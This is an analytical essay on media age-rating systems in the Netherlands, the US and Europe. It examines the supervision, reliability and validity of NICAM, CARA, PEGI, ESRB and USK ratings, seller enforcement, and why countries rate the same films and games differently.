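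NICAM upholds a complaint only if the coder misapplied the rules. A parent who thinks the rules themselves are too lax gets an explanation of them, so upheld complaints can't show that a criterion is bad. The share of ratings changed after complaints therefore measures reliability, though Mulder and colleagues list complaints among the signs of validity.

They also suggest that the sanctions deter companies, since few offend twice. Some interviewees called the sanctions "soft" and the fines easy to bear. Both could be true if companies correct mistakes quickly because corrections cost them little. But the low rate of repeat offences is weak evidence of deterrence when most errors go unnoticed the first time.

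PEGI has had a much harsher sanction. According to Gosselt and colleagues, if PEGI's complaints board decides that a game needs a higher age rating, the game comes off the shelves at once and stays off until the publisher has reprinted the packaging. The publisher also has to change its advertising. This costs far more than a €1,000 fine, so publishers have a reason to fill in the declaration carefully. The threat should be weaker for a downloaded game, since changing a label on a web page costs almost nothing.

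### Who checks NICAM?

The Dutch Media Authority has supervised the quality of NICAM's ratings since 2004, at parliament's request. NICAM checks the coders, and the authority reviews those checks, mostly by reading an annual report that NICAM writes. The authority doesn't rate films or programmes itself.

In 2019 the two bodies agreed on what the report must cover. Only coders who have passed the training and a yearly test may rate. Every two years, NICAM must compare the ratings of a random sample of 180 titles with its own reference ratings. Every three years, its academic advisers must confirm that the questionnaire still measures possible harm. If complaints rise by more than 20% in a year and a rise in the number of ratings doesn't explain it, the advisers must consider whether the questionnaire is at fault.

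These alarms respond to change, so a high but steady error rate might not set them off. The random-sample test flags a deviation of more than 6% from a two-year moving average. If standards slip slowly, the average falls too. Television ratings were 92% correct in 2016 and 90% in 2017, an average of 91%, then 86% in 2018. That five-point drop from the average would have been within the margin, but a fixed minimum, such as 90% correct, would have caught it.

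NICAM and the authority have also disagreed about how far this supervision should go. The authority wanted a more substantial role, and NICAM didn't see what had prompted the requests for more detail. The companies saw no added value in the authority's current role. NICAM conceded that having to report every year keeps its members sharp. Mulder and colleagues judged the supervision good overall, though the committee that guided their evaluation consisted of NICAM and the authority.

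### Secrecy and money

The 2006 documentary *This Film Is Not Yet Rated* criticised CARA's structure and lack of transparency. Two senators complained that CARA treated graphic violence more leniently than explicit sex, and others have called its decisions arbitrary. When *Bully*, a documentary about bullying in schools, got an R for its language, the producer Harvey Weinstein campaigned against the rating. John Fithian, who headed the cinema owners' association, replied that the rule on expletives came from surveys in which about 70% of parents thought such language deserved an R. CARA later gave a PG-13 to an edited version with three expletives, presumably by its special two-thirds vote, and the Parents Television Council complained that there was no longer a standard.

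CARA says secrecy protects its raters from pressure. That justifies withholding their names, but it doesn't explain why CARA also withholds the vote counts. It could publish each result, such as four votes for PG-13 and one for R, without identifying anyone, and parents would then know which films were close calls. CARA usually doesn't discuss how it reached a particular rating, and the anniversary report admits that this silence sometimes leads to inaccurate press coverage.

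The board's other standard reply is that parents like the ratings. In a survey that CARA released, 91% of American parents said the ratings help them make better choices (MPA, 2026). That is good evidence that parents find the ratings useful, but little evidence that any particular rating is right. A parent can find PG-13 helpful as a rough guide and still think CARA gives it to the wrong films.

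Producers pay CARA a fee that depends on the film's cost and the company's size, and is the same whatever the rating. American producers also have no rival film board to threaten to go to, which removes the usual danger when companies pay for their own assessment. The industry's influence seems stronger in the Appeals Board, where its representatives vote.

At NICAM, the industry's representatives on the governing board also make the final decisions on the criteria. Four academics formulate the criteria and advise on changes, but their advice isn't binding, and the board appoints and dismisses them. NICAM replies that the board has either followed each piece of advice, noted it or passed it to the staff for further work. "Noted" could cover advice that the board ignored. Mulder and colleagues sensibly recommended that the academics tell the Media Authority whether the board adopts their proposals.

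NICAM is also very small for the job. In 2018 it had the equivalent of about five and a half full-time staff for Kijkwijzer, to train and check around 300 coders. The number of ratings grew by 53% in three years while the budget barely changed, so the cost per rating fell from €139 to €91. Mulder and colleagues count this as a success, but it also means NICAM had less money to check each rating.

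### At the till

A correct rating protects a child only if somebody acts on it. Gosselt and colleagues tested whether sellers do by sending 11- and 15-year-olds to buy or rent films and games, or to buy cinema tickets, for which they were too young. Beforehand, 80 people judged the children's ages from their appearance to make sure they didn't look older than they were. The children made 528 attempts, and sellers complied with the age limit in 14% of them.

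Sellers complied least often when the child was only a year too young. They refused 4% of the 15-year-olds who asked for something rated 16 and 7% of the 11-year-olds who asked for something rated 12, but 31% of the 11-year-olds who asked for something rated 16. Cinemas complied most often, at 28%, compared with 10% for game shops and 3% for department stores.

Most sellers never asked about age. In 45 cases the seller asked how old the child was without asking for identification, and in 11 of those the seller went ahead with the sale although the child had answered truthfully. Nine sellers asked only for identification, and six of them still sold the product. The results date from when Dutch teenagers got their films and games on discs, so they can't show how well streaming services or app stores keep children out today.

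American cinemas have faced similar tests since 2000, when the Federal Trade Commission began sending secret shoppers to check whether they enforced the R rating. The MPAA reports that enforcement has improved significantly since then. In the Netherlands in 2008, neither Kijkwijzer nor PEGI accepted complaints about sales to minors. A parent could complain to NICAM about a wrong label, but if a shop sold an eleven-year-old a game correctly rated 16, the parent could only go to the police.

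## How often do raters agree with each other and with parents?

A seller who refuses to sell a game to a child assumes that its age rating is reliable and valid. Researchers and regulators have measured both, but much more thoroughly for some boards than for others.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is raw agreement, the share of items that two raters rate the same. Suppose two raters watch the same 100 clips and decide whether each one needs a rating of 15 or higher:

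| | Second rater: 15 or higher | Second rater: lower |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: 15 or higher | 10 | 5 |
| First rater: lower | 5 | 80 |

The two raters agree on 90 of 100 clips, so their raw agreement is 90%. But most of the clips are mild, and two raters who usually say "lower" will often agree whether or not they are paying attention. Each rater said "15 or higher" for 15% of the clips and "lower" for 85%. If they had assigned ratings at random in those proportions, both would have said "15 or higher" for 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the clips and "lower" for 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%. Chance alone would therefore produce 74.5% agreement.

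Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the raters' improvement on chance, divided by the largest improvement they could have made:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters did no better than chance. If the second rater had marked all 100 clips "lower", raw agreement would have been 85%, but kappa would have been 0. The actual kappa, which is lower than the raw agreement, also fits what a parent would care about. The two raters agreed on only half of the 20 clips that at least one of them thought needed a 15.

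Kappa depends on how common strong clips are. If half of the clips had been strong, and the raters had still disagreed about ten, kappa would have been 0.80 instead of 0.61. It is therefore risky to compare the kappa for a children's channel with the kappa for a horror festival. The basic version also treats a disagreement between ratings of 6 and 16 as no worse than one between 14 and 16. A weighted version suits age ratings better because it counts small disagreements less than large ones.

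### The Dutch coders' test

The most detailed public figures come from the Netherlands. In NICAM's yearly test, all coders classify the same film or television episode. Mulder and colleagues report that 74% of coders matched the reference rating in 2015, 63% in 2016, 85% in 2017 and 77% in 2018. Coders who fail must retake the test.

These percentages measure agreement with an expert key, so they can't be compared with raw agreement between two independent raters or with kappa. But because all the coders rate the same title, the percentages do put bounds on how often two coders agreed with each other. In 2018, the chance that two randomly chosen coders both matched the key was 0.77 × 0.77, or 59%. Two coders who both missed it may have made the same mistake, which adds at most 0.23 × 0.23, or about 5%, so two coders agreed between 59% and 65% of the time. For the 2016 title, the same calculation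 gives between 40% and 53%.

The changes from year to year are hard to interpret because each year's figure depends on a single title. For its first test, in 2005, NICAM sent every coder a DVD with three clips, each ten to fifteen minutes long. *Metatoezicht NICAM* (2006), a letter from the Dutch Media Authority (Commissariaat voor de Media) to the government, reports that 97% of coders matched the reference rating on the first clip, but only 68% and 69% did on the other two. The coders were the same, so the gap of almost 30 points came from the clips. The rise from 63% in 2016 to 85% in 2017 could likewise be due only to an easier title.

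The 2005 test was more useful for finding out why coders disagreed. They had trouble judging whether something happened "often" in a clip of a few minutes, so NICAM decided to test them on complete productions instead. NICAM thought the test could reveal such problems but not establish how reliable the ratings were. The authority agreed that the results weren't representative, but still valued the test as a way to remove coders from the list, retrain the rest and find troublesome questions.

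Mulder and colleagues nevertheless used the later tests as evidence that the ratings are reliable, because a majority of coders matched the reference each year. NICAM's original view seems more sensible, since one film can't represent thousands of titles and a majority is a weak standard when 37% of trained coders got the 2016 title wrong.

### Spot checks on real ratings

NICAM's random spot checks are better evidence because they compare ratings that companies actually issued with the reference ratings. The full results for the four years also cover how often promotional clips carried the right pictograms:

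| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema | 100% | 100% | 87% | 93% |
| Television | 90% | 92% | 90% | 86% |
| Video on demand | 67% | 87% | 71% | 89% |
| Pictograms on promotional clips | 76% | 78% | 67% | 79% |

In 2006 the Commissariaat voor de Media classed scores of 90% or more as good, 80% to 90% as sufficient and anything lower as insufficient. It wanted any score below 90% to improve within a year. By that scale, video on demand was insufficient in 2015 and 2017, and the coders' test was insufficient in every year but 2017. In a 2020 letter to parliament, the responsible minister, Slob, nevertheless called the quality of the ratings high, citing the 2018 figures for cinema and television (Tweede Kamer, *Toekomst mediabeleid*, 2020). That description is generous to television, which had risen only from 83% in 2005 to 86% in 2018. Cinema scored 93% in both years.

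Small changes in the table may be noise. The sample sizes are unknown, but NICAM later agreed to check 180 titles. If it had divided that many equally among cinema, television and video on demand, each percentage would be based on 60 titles, and a score of 90% would have a margin of error of about eight points either way. The fall in television from 90% to 86% would be well within that margin. The swings in video on demand are harder to attribute to noise, unless the samples were very small.

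Some of the errors came from not knowing the rules rather than from poor judgment, so a clearer definition of violence wouldn't have prevented them. In 2005 NICAM found that 16 of the 74 cinema trailers it checked had no rating, because some companies didn't know that trailers need their own.

In the 2018 test, 77% of coders passed, while between 86% and 93% of ratings passed the spot checks. One likely reason for the gap is that a large part of any broadcaster's schedule is easy to rate. A coder who is poor at judging violence will still rate a cooking programme correctly, and the spot checks count that as a success. Kappa is meant to correct for this, but calculating it would require a table of coders' ratings against reference ratings, which Mulder and colleagues don't provide. The spot checks also assume that NICAM's experts are right. If two experts would sometimes disagree about the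 reference rating, some of the coders' apparent errors are differences of opinion.

The 2018 figures seem to be the latest readily available, although NICAM still has to report to the authority every year. Tweede Kamer's *Toekomst mediabeleid* (2021) describes an agreement under which the authority checks whether the report is complete, understandable and plausible. The 2018 figures may overstate agreement under the present system, because Kijkwijzer adopted a finer set of ages, including 14, in January 2020, and more boundaries between categories give coders more chances to disagree.

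### CARA and the BBFC

Comparable figures for CARA and the BBFC don't seem to be readily available, although either may have collected them internally. Both survey the public, but a survey of parents can't measure whether two raters would give the same film the same rating.

The most useful figure for a board that votes would be how often two separate panels reach the same result. If 60% of American parents would rate a film R, as in the earlier example, two panels of five randomly chosen parents would agree only about 57% of the time, even if every parent voted carefully. CARA's trained raters should agree more often than this on close films, but without data nobody outside CARA can tell how much more often.

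### When parents rate the same films

Agreement among raters is of little use if they all misjudge what parents want. Walsh and Gentile (2001) tested for this in *A Validity Test of Movie, Television, and Video-Game Ratings* by having parents rate 276 films, 253 television programmes and 166 games from 1997 to 1999. They wrote that the three American rating systems didn't seem to undergo any such testing.

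Walsh and Gentile recruited 55 adults through a local newspaper, of whom 48 were parents or grandparents and seven were child-development professionals. Each received five hours of training in KidScore, a form with six-point scales for violence, fear, language, nudity and other content, and for suitability at ages 3–7, 8–12 and 13–17. At least five people rated each title independently, without knowing that the researchers would compare their ratings with the industry's. They averaged the scores and converted them to a green light (suitable), yellow (caution) or red (not recommended).

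These results are for the age groups that the labels might seem to fit. TV-Y means a show is suitable for all children, and E and T are the game ratings for "everyone" and "teen".

| Industry rating | Age group | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G films | 3–7 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| PG films | 8–12 | 63% | 29% | 8% |
| PG-13 films | 13–17 | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| TV-Y programmes | 3–7 | 76% | 16% | 8% |
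| TV-PG programmes | 8–12 | 23% | 39% | 38% |
| TV-14 programmes | 13–17 | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| E games | 3–7 | 67% | 15% | 18% |
| T games | 13–17 | 43% | 39% | 18% |

Walsh and Gentile concluded that the industry was too lenient, but their test was too strict. They assumed that under a fully valid system parents would give every PG film a green light for ages 8 to 12 and every PG-13 film a green light for ages 13 to 17. PG itself calls for parental guidance, so a parent who gives a PG film a yellow light agrees with the label. If yellow counts as agreement, the parents accepted 92% of the films in each category for those age groups, which is a good result for CARA.

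Television ratings do badly even on this generous reading. The parents gave a red light to 38% of TV-PG programmes for ages 8 to 12 and to half of TV-14 programmes for teenagers. Some parents may have been thinking of thirteen-year-olds, who are teenagers but too young for TV-14, though this seems unlikely to explain red lights for half of the programmes. The television ratings had existed only since 1997, so the study tested them in their first years. The contrast with films suggests that parents couldn't safely assume that "PG" meant the same thing on television and in the cinema.

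The parents agreed with the industry much more often about the strongest material. In Walsh and Gentile's data, the parents still gave 5% of R-rated films a green light for teenagers and 19% a yellow one, so their description of this agreement as unanimous isn't quite right.

The results may not apply to other parents, because 42 of the 55 raters were women and 35 had studied child development or worked with children. Walsh and Gentile acknowledge the possible bias but point to a random survey of 600 households, in which 87% of parents agreed with the KidScore ratings. But those parents were evaluating ratings they had been given, and it is easier to accept a reasonable rating than to arrive at the same one independently. KidScore also belonged to the researchers' own institute, which published it as guidance for parents.

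KidScore's reliability is hard to judge. Walsh and Gentile report a correlation of 0.73 between raters, which they consider sufficient, but a correlation measures whether raters put titles in a similar order, not whether they give the same scores. If one parent always scored titles one point more strictly than another, their scores would correlate perfectly but never match. Averaging also hides disagreement within a panel, since the scores of three lenient parents and two strict ones could average out to a yellow light that none of them would have chosen.

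Walsh and Gentile also named violence as the main kind of content associated with disagreement. That fits G-rated films, where the amount and portrayal of violence predicted most of the disagreement about young children. It fits television less well, because for viewers over seven the best predictors were offensive language, illegal or harmful behaviour, frightening scenes and sex. These results are partly circular, because the same parents rated both the content and its suitability. A parent who disliked a programme could easily have marked it down on both.

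### Content that the labels leave out

Content descriptors are easier to check than age ratings because a researcher can play a game and look for what the label mentions. Haninger and Thompson (2004), in *Content and Ratings of Teen-Rated Video Games*, randomly chose 81 of the 396 T-rated console games released in the United States by April 2001 and played each for at least an hour. They recorded what they saw and compared it with the descriptors that the ESRB, the American games board, had assigned.

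In 39 of the games (48%), the researchers found content that could have warranted a descriptor but had none, with 51 such omissions in all. Seven games had a descriptor for content the researchers didn't see, though that content may have appeared after they stopped playing.

The results varied greatly by subject. Haninger and Thompson saw violence in 79 games, 77 of which had a violence descriptor. They saw alcohol, tobacco or other drugs in 12 games, only one of which had a matching descriptor. Like raw agreement, the violence result can mislead, because chance alone would produce a similar figure. The ESRB had given 94% of all T-rated games a violence descriptor, and 98% of the sampled games were violent. If the ESRB had assigned violence descriptors at random at that rate, about 92% of the sampled games would still have had both violence and the descriptor, compared with the actual 95%.

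Two years later Thompson, Tepichin and Haninger repeated the exercise with a random quarter of the 147 console games rated M, for ages 17 and over. According to Harvard Gazette's *Study finds M-rated video games contain violence, sexual themes, substances, and profanity* (2006), 81% of the sampled games contained something the box didn't mention. HealthDay's *Video Games Labels May Omit Some Violent Content* counts 45 examples of such content in 29 games. The researchers concluded that parents could generally trust a descriptor on the box, but shouldn't take a missing one to mean the content was absent.

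A board can leave out a descriptor without violating its own standards. It may reasonably decide that a cigarette in the background of a very violent game isn't worth space on the box, and CARA deliberately lists only the content that led to the rating. But a parent who worries mainly about smoking can't know that the board left it out. An hour of play covers only a small part of many games, so both studies probably missed some unlabelled content.

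American television had a similar problem. In 1998 research by Kunkel and colleagues, cited by Walsh and Gentile, about eight in ten programmes with violent or sexual behaviour lacked the V or S descriptor that the guidelines called for.

A clear criterion doesn't solve this by itself. Loot boxes, which players pay for without knowing what they will get, are either in a game or not, so labeling them takes hardly any judgment. In 2020 the ESRB and PEGI introduced a label for purchases with random contents. To see whether companies used it, Xiao (2023), in *Beneath the label*, downloaded 100 games with loot boxes from the Google Play store, and 71 of them lacked the label, according to the news report *Lawyer claims lack of compliance by game makers for labels on games* (2023). One of the main reasons was that the boards hadn't applied the label to older games. Two raters given those games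 and the definition would probably have agreed almost perfectly, but nobody had checked many of the games against it.

### Why parents trust ratings they disagree with

Dutch parents trust Kijkwijzer much more often than they agree with it. Mulder and colleagues report surveys by the research firm GfK:

| | 2004 | 2015 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider the age advice fairly or completely reliable | 84% | 90% | 94% |
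| Often or always agree with the age advice | 52% | 65% | 60% |

The fall in agreement after 2015 could be due to chance, since each survey covered only about 500 parents of children aged 3 to 15. The 34-point gap in 2017 is far too large to be due to chance.

Part of the gap between the two figures comes from the questions. The 94% includes parents who consider the advice only fairly reliable, while the 60% leaves out parents who agree with it "sometimes". The Dutch word for "reliable", *betrouwbaar*, also means "trustworthy", so few parents were probably thinking about whether coders agreed with each other. A parent can also find a rating useful without agreeing with it. If Kijkwijzer always seems a few years too strict for her son, she can subtract those years and rely on the result.

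Mulder and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between families. Children differ in what harms them and parents differ in what they consider suitable, so no single age could satisfy everyone. They therefore think parents' agreement is a poor measure of the system's quality. This seems partly right, especially as Kijkwijzer rates possible harm and leaves suitability to parents. But parents' trust may be a poor measure too, because few parents can tell whether a film harms children, and most have probably never compared a rating with the questionnaire behind it.

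The Dutch Media Authority (Commissariaat voor de Media) gave too much weight to public trust in the ratings. In 2006 it called public surveys the most suitable indicators of validity and cited large majorities who found the ratings sensible and at least fairly reliable. It didn't mention that only about half of parents often or always agreed with the ratings.

High trust is also common in the United States. In a 2018 survey for the board that oversees American television ratings, nearly 95% of 1,018 parents were satisfied with the ratings' accuracy, according to HispanicAd's *High Usage and Favorable Views of TV Parental Guidelines*. The ratings may have improved since Walsh and Gentile's study, but the two studies also measured different things. It is much easier for parents to be satisfied with ratings in general than to independently give a particular programme the same rating. Iowa State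 University's *Parents prefer media content ratings system in national study led by ISU's* (2011) describes surveys of 2,392 American parents, led by Gentile, who appreciated having ratings but preferred detailed information about content to an age rating.

The Dutch percentages also don't show whether the parents who disagreed found the ratings too strict or too lenient. If they split evenly, the age limits may be about as good as a single set of limits can be. If most found the ratings too lenient, NICAM should probably raise some of the limits. A parents' association, Ouders en Coo, complained in 2004 that ten films were rated too low. The responsible minister found no sign that the ratings were inaccurate (Steenmeijer, 2004, *Netherlands*). Both could have been right, because a coder can answer every question correctly and still produce an age that most parents would consider too low.

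## Why do countries rate the same film or game differently?

Sweden let children of any age see the romantic comedy *My Best Friend's Wedding* but set a minimum age of 11 for the monster film *Godzilla*. Australia rated the comedy more strictly, giving it an M (not recommended for people under 15) and *Godzilla* a PG. The United States rated both films PG-13. *The antecedents and consequences of restrictive age-based ratings* (Leenders and Eliashberg, 2011) uses these ratings to illustrate how much countries differ. Other researchers have found similar differences across thousands of films, so careless rating probably doesn't explain them.

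### Different weights for the same content

Price, Palsson and Gentile (2014) estimated how much violence, sex and profanity each count towards a mature rating in different countries. They compared the ratings that over 1,000 films received around the world with measurements of each film's content from one of two companies, Screen It or Kids in Mind. If a country gives violence a large weight, more violence makes a mature rating much more likely, even when the amount of sex and profanity stays the same.

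The United States and the Asian countries gave sex the most weight. The Scandinavian countries gave it the least, and gave violence the most. Among English-speaking countries, the United States gave the most weight to profanity and the least to violence. That fits CARA's rules, which count expletives but not violent acts.

Weights alone can produce opposite ratings. Suppose raters in two countries agree exactly on how much violence and sex two invented films contain, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each country then calculates a score:

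score = (weight of violence × violence) + (weight of sex × sex)

Country A gives violence a weight of 0.7 and sex a weight of 0.3, and country B does the reverse:

| | Violence | Sex | Score in A | Score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film X | 8 | 2 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Film Y | 2 | 8 | 3.8 | 6.2 |

If both countries restrict films that score above 5, A restricts only film X and B restricts only film Y. Neither country is stricter overall, so comparing their average ratings would not show this difference.

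Two boards can have opposite priorities and still rank most films in a similar order, so a correlation between the two countries' scores might also not reveal the difference. If violence and sex varied equally and independently across many films, the scores would still correlate at 0.72, because each country gives some weight to both. If violent films also tended to contain more sex, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two, that figure would rise to 0.90.

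A larger and more recent dataset mostly supports the pattern that Price and colleagues found. The film researcher Follows, in *Which countries care most about sex in movies?*, collected ratings from 44 countries for 5,918 films released between 2000 and 2023. He calculated how closely each country's ratings rose with the amount of sex in a film, and later Follows did the same for violence. A correlation of 1 would mean that ratings rose exactly in step with the content, and 0 would mean no such relationship:

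| | Violence | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Sweden | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| Denmark | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Canada | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| United Kingdom | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Singapore | 0.37 | 0.56 |

Japan had the highest correlation for sex, at 0.59. The United States had 0.44, the same as Britain and lower than Ireland or Canada, so these figures don't support grouping it with the Asian countries. Follows's *Which countries are most offended by swearing in films?* reports that the United States and South Africa share the highest correlation for swearing, at 0.67, which supports the United States' reputation for concern about language.

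These correlations don't show how much weight a board gives each kind of content. If films with a lot of sex also tend to have a lot of swearing, a board that cared only about swearing would still appear to care about sex. Follows takes Italy's low correlations for violence (0.38) and swearing (0.32) as a sign that it tolerates both, but a country that gives most films its lowest rating will have low correlations with every kind of content. Comparing figures within one country is safer. Sweden applied the same scale to violence and sex, so the gap between its correlations for violence (0.71) and sex (0.16) is good evidence that it treats them differently.

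### The same games under three systems

Games show a similar contrast between Germany and the United States. Dogruel and Joeckel (2013), in *Video game rating systems in the US and Europe*, compared the ratings that the USK, PEGI and the ESRB gave 182 popular games. They took the 50 best-selling titles in each region for each year from 2008 to 2010, many of which appeared on several lists. They also discuss some well-known games that the systems treated very differently:

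| | USK (Germany) | PEGI (Europe) | ESRB (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Call of Duty*, a war game | 18 | 16 | Teen (13) |
| *The Sims 2*, a game about everyday life | All ages | 7 | Teen (13) |
| *The Sims 3* | 6 | 12 | Teen (13) |

The ESRB rated the war game and *The Sims 2* for the same age group, while the USK put them at opposite ends of its scale. The ESRB's descriptors for *The Sims 2* included sexual themes.

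Such cases seem to be exceptions. When Dogruel and Joeckel ranked the best-selling games by age category, the correlation was 0.95 between the ESRB and PEGI, 0.87 between the ESRB and the USK, and 0.86 between the USK and PEGI. They concluded that the systems reach largely similar results and differ mainly in the age categories they use. This is probably right for most games, but the correlations overstate the agreement. About half of the games fell into the lowest category that each system commonly used, and raters have little to disagree about in a football game. Ratings can also correlate highly when the systems have different priorities, as the invented films show.

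The effect of the categories is clearest in the share of best-selling games that each system allowed at a given age:

| Child's age | USK | PEGI | ESRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 61% | 47% | 51% |
| 10 | 61% | 55% | 60% |
| 13 | 68% | 67% | 74% |
| 16 | 76% | 78% | 74% |
| 17 | 76% | 78% | 100% |

The ESRB was the most lenient of the three for a 13-year-old and the strictest for a 16-year-old because it has no category that begins between 13 and 17, whereas the USK and PEGI can choose 16. If a game is slightly too strong for 13-year-olds, ESRB raters have to rate it 17, and they may be tempted to rate it 13 instead.

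The content descriptors give a better idea of what each board objects to. PEGI gave its violence descriptor to all 32 games that the ESRB had labelled for intense violence, but to only 11 of the 29 labelled for cartoon violence. Similarly, it gave its language descriptor to 31 of the 36 games that the ESRB had labelled for strong language, but to only 14 of the 45 labelled for milder language. The boards therefore disagreed mainly about whether mild content needed a warning.

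By contrast, PEGI used its descriptor for sex only five times, and the ESRB had labelled just one of those games for sexual content. Dogruel and Joeckel attribute this to different attitudes, arguing that Europeans wouldn't think parents need a warning about two clothed adults kissing. Five games are too few to show what PEGI considers sexual, but its rare use of the label fits their explanation.

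Dogruel and Joeckel also surveyed 12- and 13-year-olds about their three favourite games. Of the German children who named any, 25% named at least one game that the USK rated for older players, compared with 16% by the ESRB's ratings. The ESRB figure is slightly low because they counted Teen games as suitable for 12-year-olds. Among American children, the figures were 28% by the ESRB's ratings and 34% by the USK's, a difference that could be due to chance. Adopting another country's system would therefore change whether some of children's favourite games were rated suitable for them, but not most.

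### Does the make-up of a board matter?

Countries also differ in who sits on their boards. Leenders and Eliashberg tried to measure how this affects ratings, using 1,076 ratings of mainstream, mostly Hollywood, films in nine countries from 1996 to 2000. They converted each rating into the minimum recommended age for watching without a parent. The average age was 14.1 in the United States, 13.0 in Australia, 12.8 in Britain, 7.7 in Spain, 2.7 in Italy and 1.6 in France. The differences remained when they compared only the same films, and when they included only versions with the same running time, so local cuts can't explain them.

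Converting ratings to minimum ages exaggerates some of the differences. Leenders and Eliashberg counted PG as a minimum age of 10, although PG ratings typically set no age. Sweden's highest category was 15, so even its most restricted films raised its average less than an 18 raised Britain's. Leenders and Eliashberg also report that Italy rated 19% of its films for all ages, which must be too low. Italy's lowest restricted category was 14, so its average of 2.7 is possible only if at least 81% of its films had no age limit.

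In the same study, violence raised the minimum age by about three years, gore by two and a half and sex by more than one and a half, after allowing for other characteristics. Boards that included experts in fields such as psychology set ages about eight years lower than boards of laypeople. The minimum age rose with board size, by about a fifth of a year for each additional member. Industry representation made no clear difference, although one might expect companies to push for lenient ratings.

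The evidence is too weak to support Leenders and Eliashberg's suggestion that a government could make ratings stricter by choosing a larger board with more laypeople. Only France and Italy had experts on their boards, and they were also by far the most lenient countries, so the effect of experts can't be distinguished from the effect of anything else the two countries have in common. The study has over a thousand ratings but only nine boards, and it uses six national characteristics to explain the differences between them. Six irrelevant characteristics would, on average, account for three-quarters of the variation among nine national averages. A convincing test would have experts and laypeople in the same country rate the same films separately.

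The results for national culture have the same weakness. Leenders and Eliashberg used scores from the psychologist Geert Hofstede for how individualistic a country is, how much it values competition and success (which he calls "masculinity"), and how threatened its people feel by uncertainty. Ratings were stricter in individualistic and "masculine" countries and more lenient where people disliked uncertainty. They suggest this is because people who avoid uncertainty take fewer risks, so films are less likely to lead them into dangerous behaviour. But they had also proposed the opposite hypothesis, that a cautious country would have a cautious board. Because they had an explanation for either result, the finding does little to show why the countries differ.

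Their remarks about particular countries are more plausible. Spain had heavy censorship until 1975, and they think its lenient ratings may reflect a lasting dislike of official restrictions. The difference in values would then be about restriction rather than about violence or sex. A Spaniard could find a film just as disturbing as an American does and still object to a board keeping teenagers out.

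### Values, purposes and procedures

Bradshaw and Hawkins (2013), in *Film Classification Systems as Indicators of Cultural Values*, argue that no two nations classify films exactly alike, just as no two groups have exactly the same values. Values matter, but two countries with identical values could still rate a film differently if their boards had different purposes or procedures.

US film ratings show how a board's purpose affects its decisions. CARA aims to reflect parents' views, an aim that the Motion Picture Association's *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings* (2026) restates. If parents worry more about sex than violence, CARA can give sex more weight and still meet that aim. Price and colleagues find its ratings puzzling because, of the three kinds of content they studied, violence has the strongest evidence of harm to children, but CARA does not set out to rate for harm.

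PSB Insights' *American Parents' views of Movie Ratings*, a survey for the association, lists graphic sex, nudity, sexual assault, hard drugs, suicide and one racial slur as parents' greatest concerns. Parents were more divided about violence in PG-13 films, and their answers depended on the kind of weapon, how graphic the scene was and how much violence there was. This is reasonable evidence that CARA's priorities match those of parents, though the ratings may also have shaped parents' views. Parents who grew up with violent PG-13 films may have learned from the ratings what a PG-13 film normally contains.

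Two boards that want to help children may still rate the same film differently because their labels mean different things. A Council of Europe text distinguishes the age below which a film could damage a child's development from the age at which a child can understand it. A board could correctly give a harmless but complicated film a low age under the first meaning and a higher one under the second.

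A rating's legal force can also matter. Another Council of Europe text explains that a country that trusts parents to protect their children may only need to advise them, while one that doubts that they can may make age limits binding. Raters might reasonably hesitate more over an age limit that bars children from the cinema than over one that parents can ignore.

These differences of purpose limit what a board can learn by comparing its ratings with foreign ones. Every year NICAM compares the Dutch ratings of 48 films with those in Germany, Britain, Austria, Denmark and Sweden, and reviews any Dutch rating that differs. Mulder and colleagues report that this never led NICAM to change a rating. NICAM concluded that its ratings largely agreed with those abroad and all suited the films. NICAM's 2019 agreement with the Dutch Media Authority calls for comparisons with countries that also rate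 possible harm rather than suitability. But Mulder and colleagues acknowledge that foreign boards also consider context and suitability, and sometimes have different norms for sex and violence.

NICAM can therefore attribute almost any discrepancy to another country's purposes or values. If the ratings of the 48 films were wrong as often as the cinema ratings in NICAM's own spot checks, about six were wrong in 2017 and three in 2018. These films may have been rated more carefully because they were better known than most, or NICAM may already have corrected the errors. But a check that never leads NICAM to change a rating is weak evidence that its ratings are right.

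Australia has used foreign ratings more productively. Federman's *Media Ratings Systems* describes how the Australian board in the 1990s collected foreign reviews and ratings before it watched a film. A senior classifier used them to judge how controversial the film might be. Most films went to a panel of three, but the whole board might watch a controversial one. This approach uses disagreement abroad as a reason to look more carefully, without assuming that any other country is right. Raters who know the foreign ratings may drift towards them, so it would be better to show those ratings only to the person who chooses the panel.

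Procedures can also change a rating by themselves. Countries A and B each restricted only one of the two invented films because they used a weighted average. If either country used the highest score instead, as Kijkwijzer does with its ages, both films would score 8 and that country would restrict both, even though its raters saw the same content and its citizens held the same values. The ESRB has no category between 13 and 17, which is another purely procedural cause of different ratings.

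None of these studies can show how much each cause contributes to the difference between countries, because values, purposes and procedures all differ at once. Researchers could separate the causes by varying one at a time. For example, they could have American and Dutch parents rate the same films using the same form and instructions. Any remaining difference would come mostly from values.

### One international standard or many local ones?

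Differing ratings can confuse people and create work for companies, which is the practical case for a single standard. In a study for the European Commission, the consultancy KEA found that ratings varied between European countries and even between media within one country. Contributors to EU Kids Online, a European research project, saw no serious obstacle in principle to one European system for all media. Iceland had already adopted PEGI for console games and planned to extend it to television and DVDs.

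Dogruel and Joeckel also favour international ratings for games. They argue that the existing systems give similar results, and that PEGI shows countries can compromise without settling for the lowest common denominator. They criticise Germany for keeping its own system while PEGI symbols also appear on many game boxes there, because parents could see two different ages for the same game.

The case for a common standard is strongest when the concern is harm. If a scene gives seven-year-olds in Oslo nightmares, it will probably do the same to seven-year-olds in Madrid. Children's experiences vary between countries, but they also vary a great deal within them. A country that wants to allow such a scene should have evidence that its children react differently, not just a board that has always allowed it.

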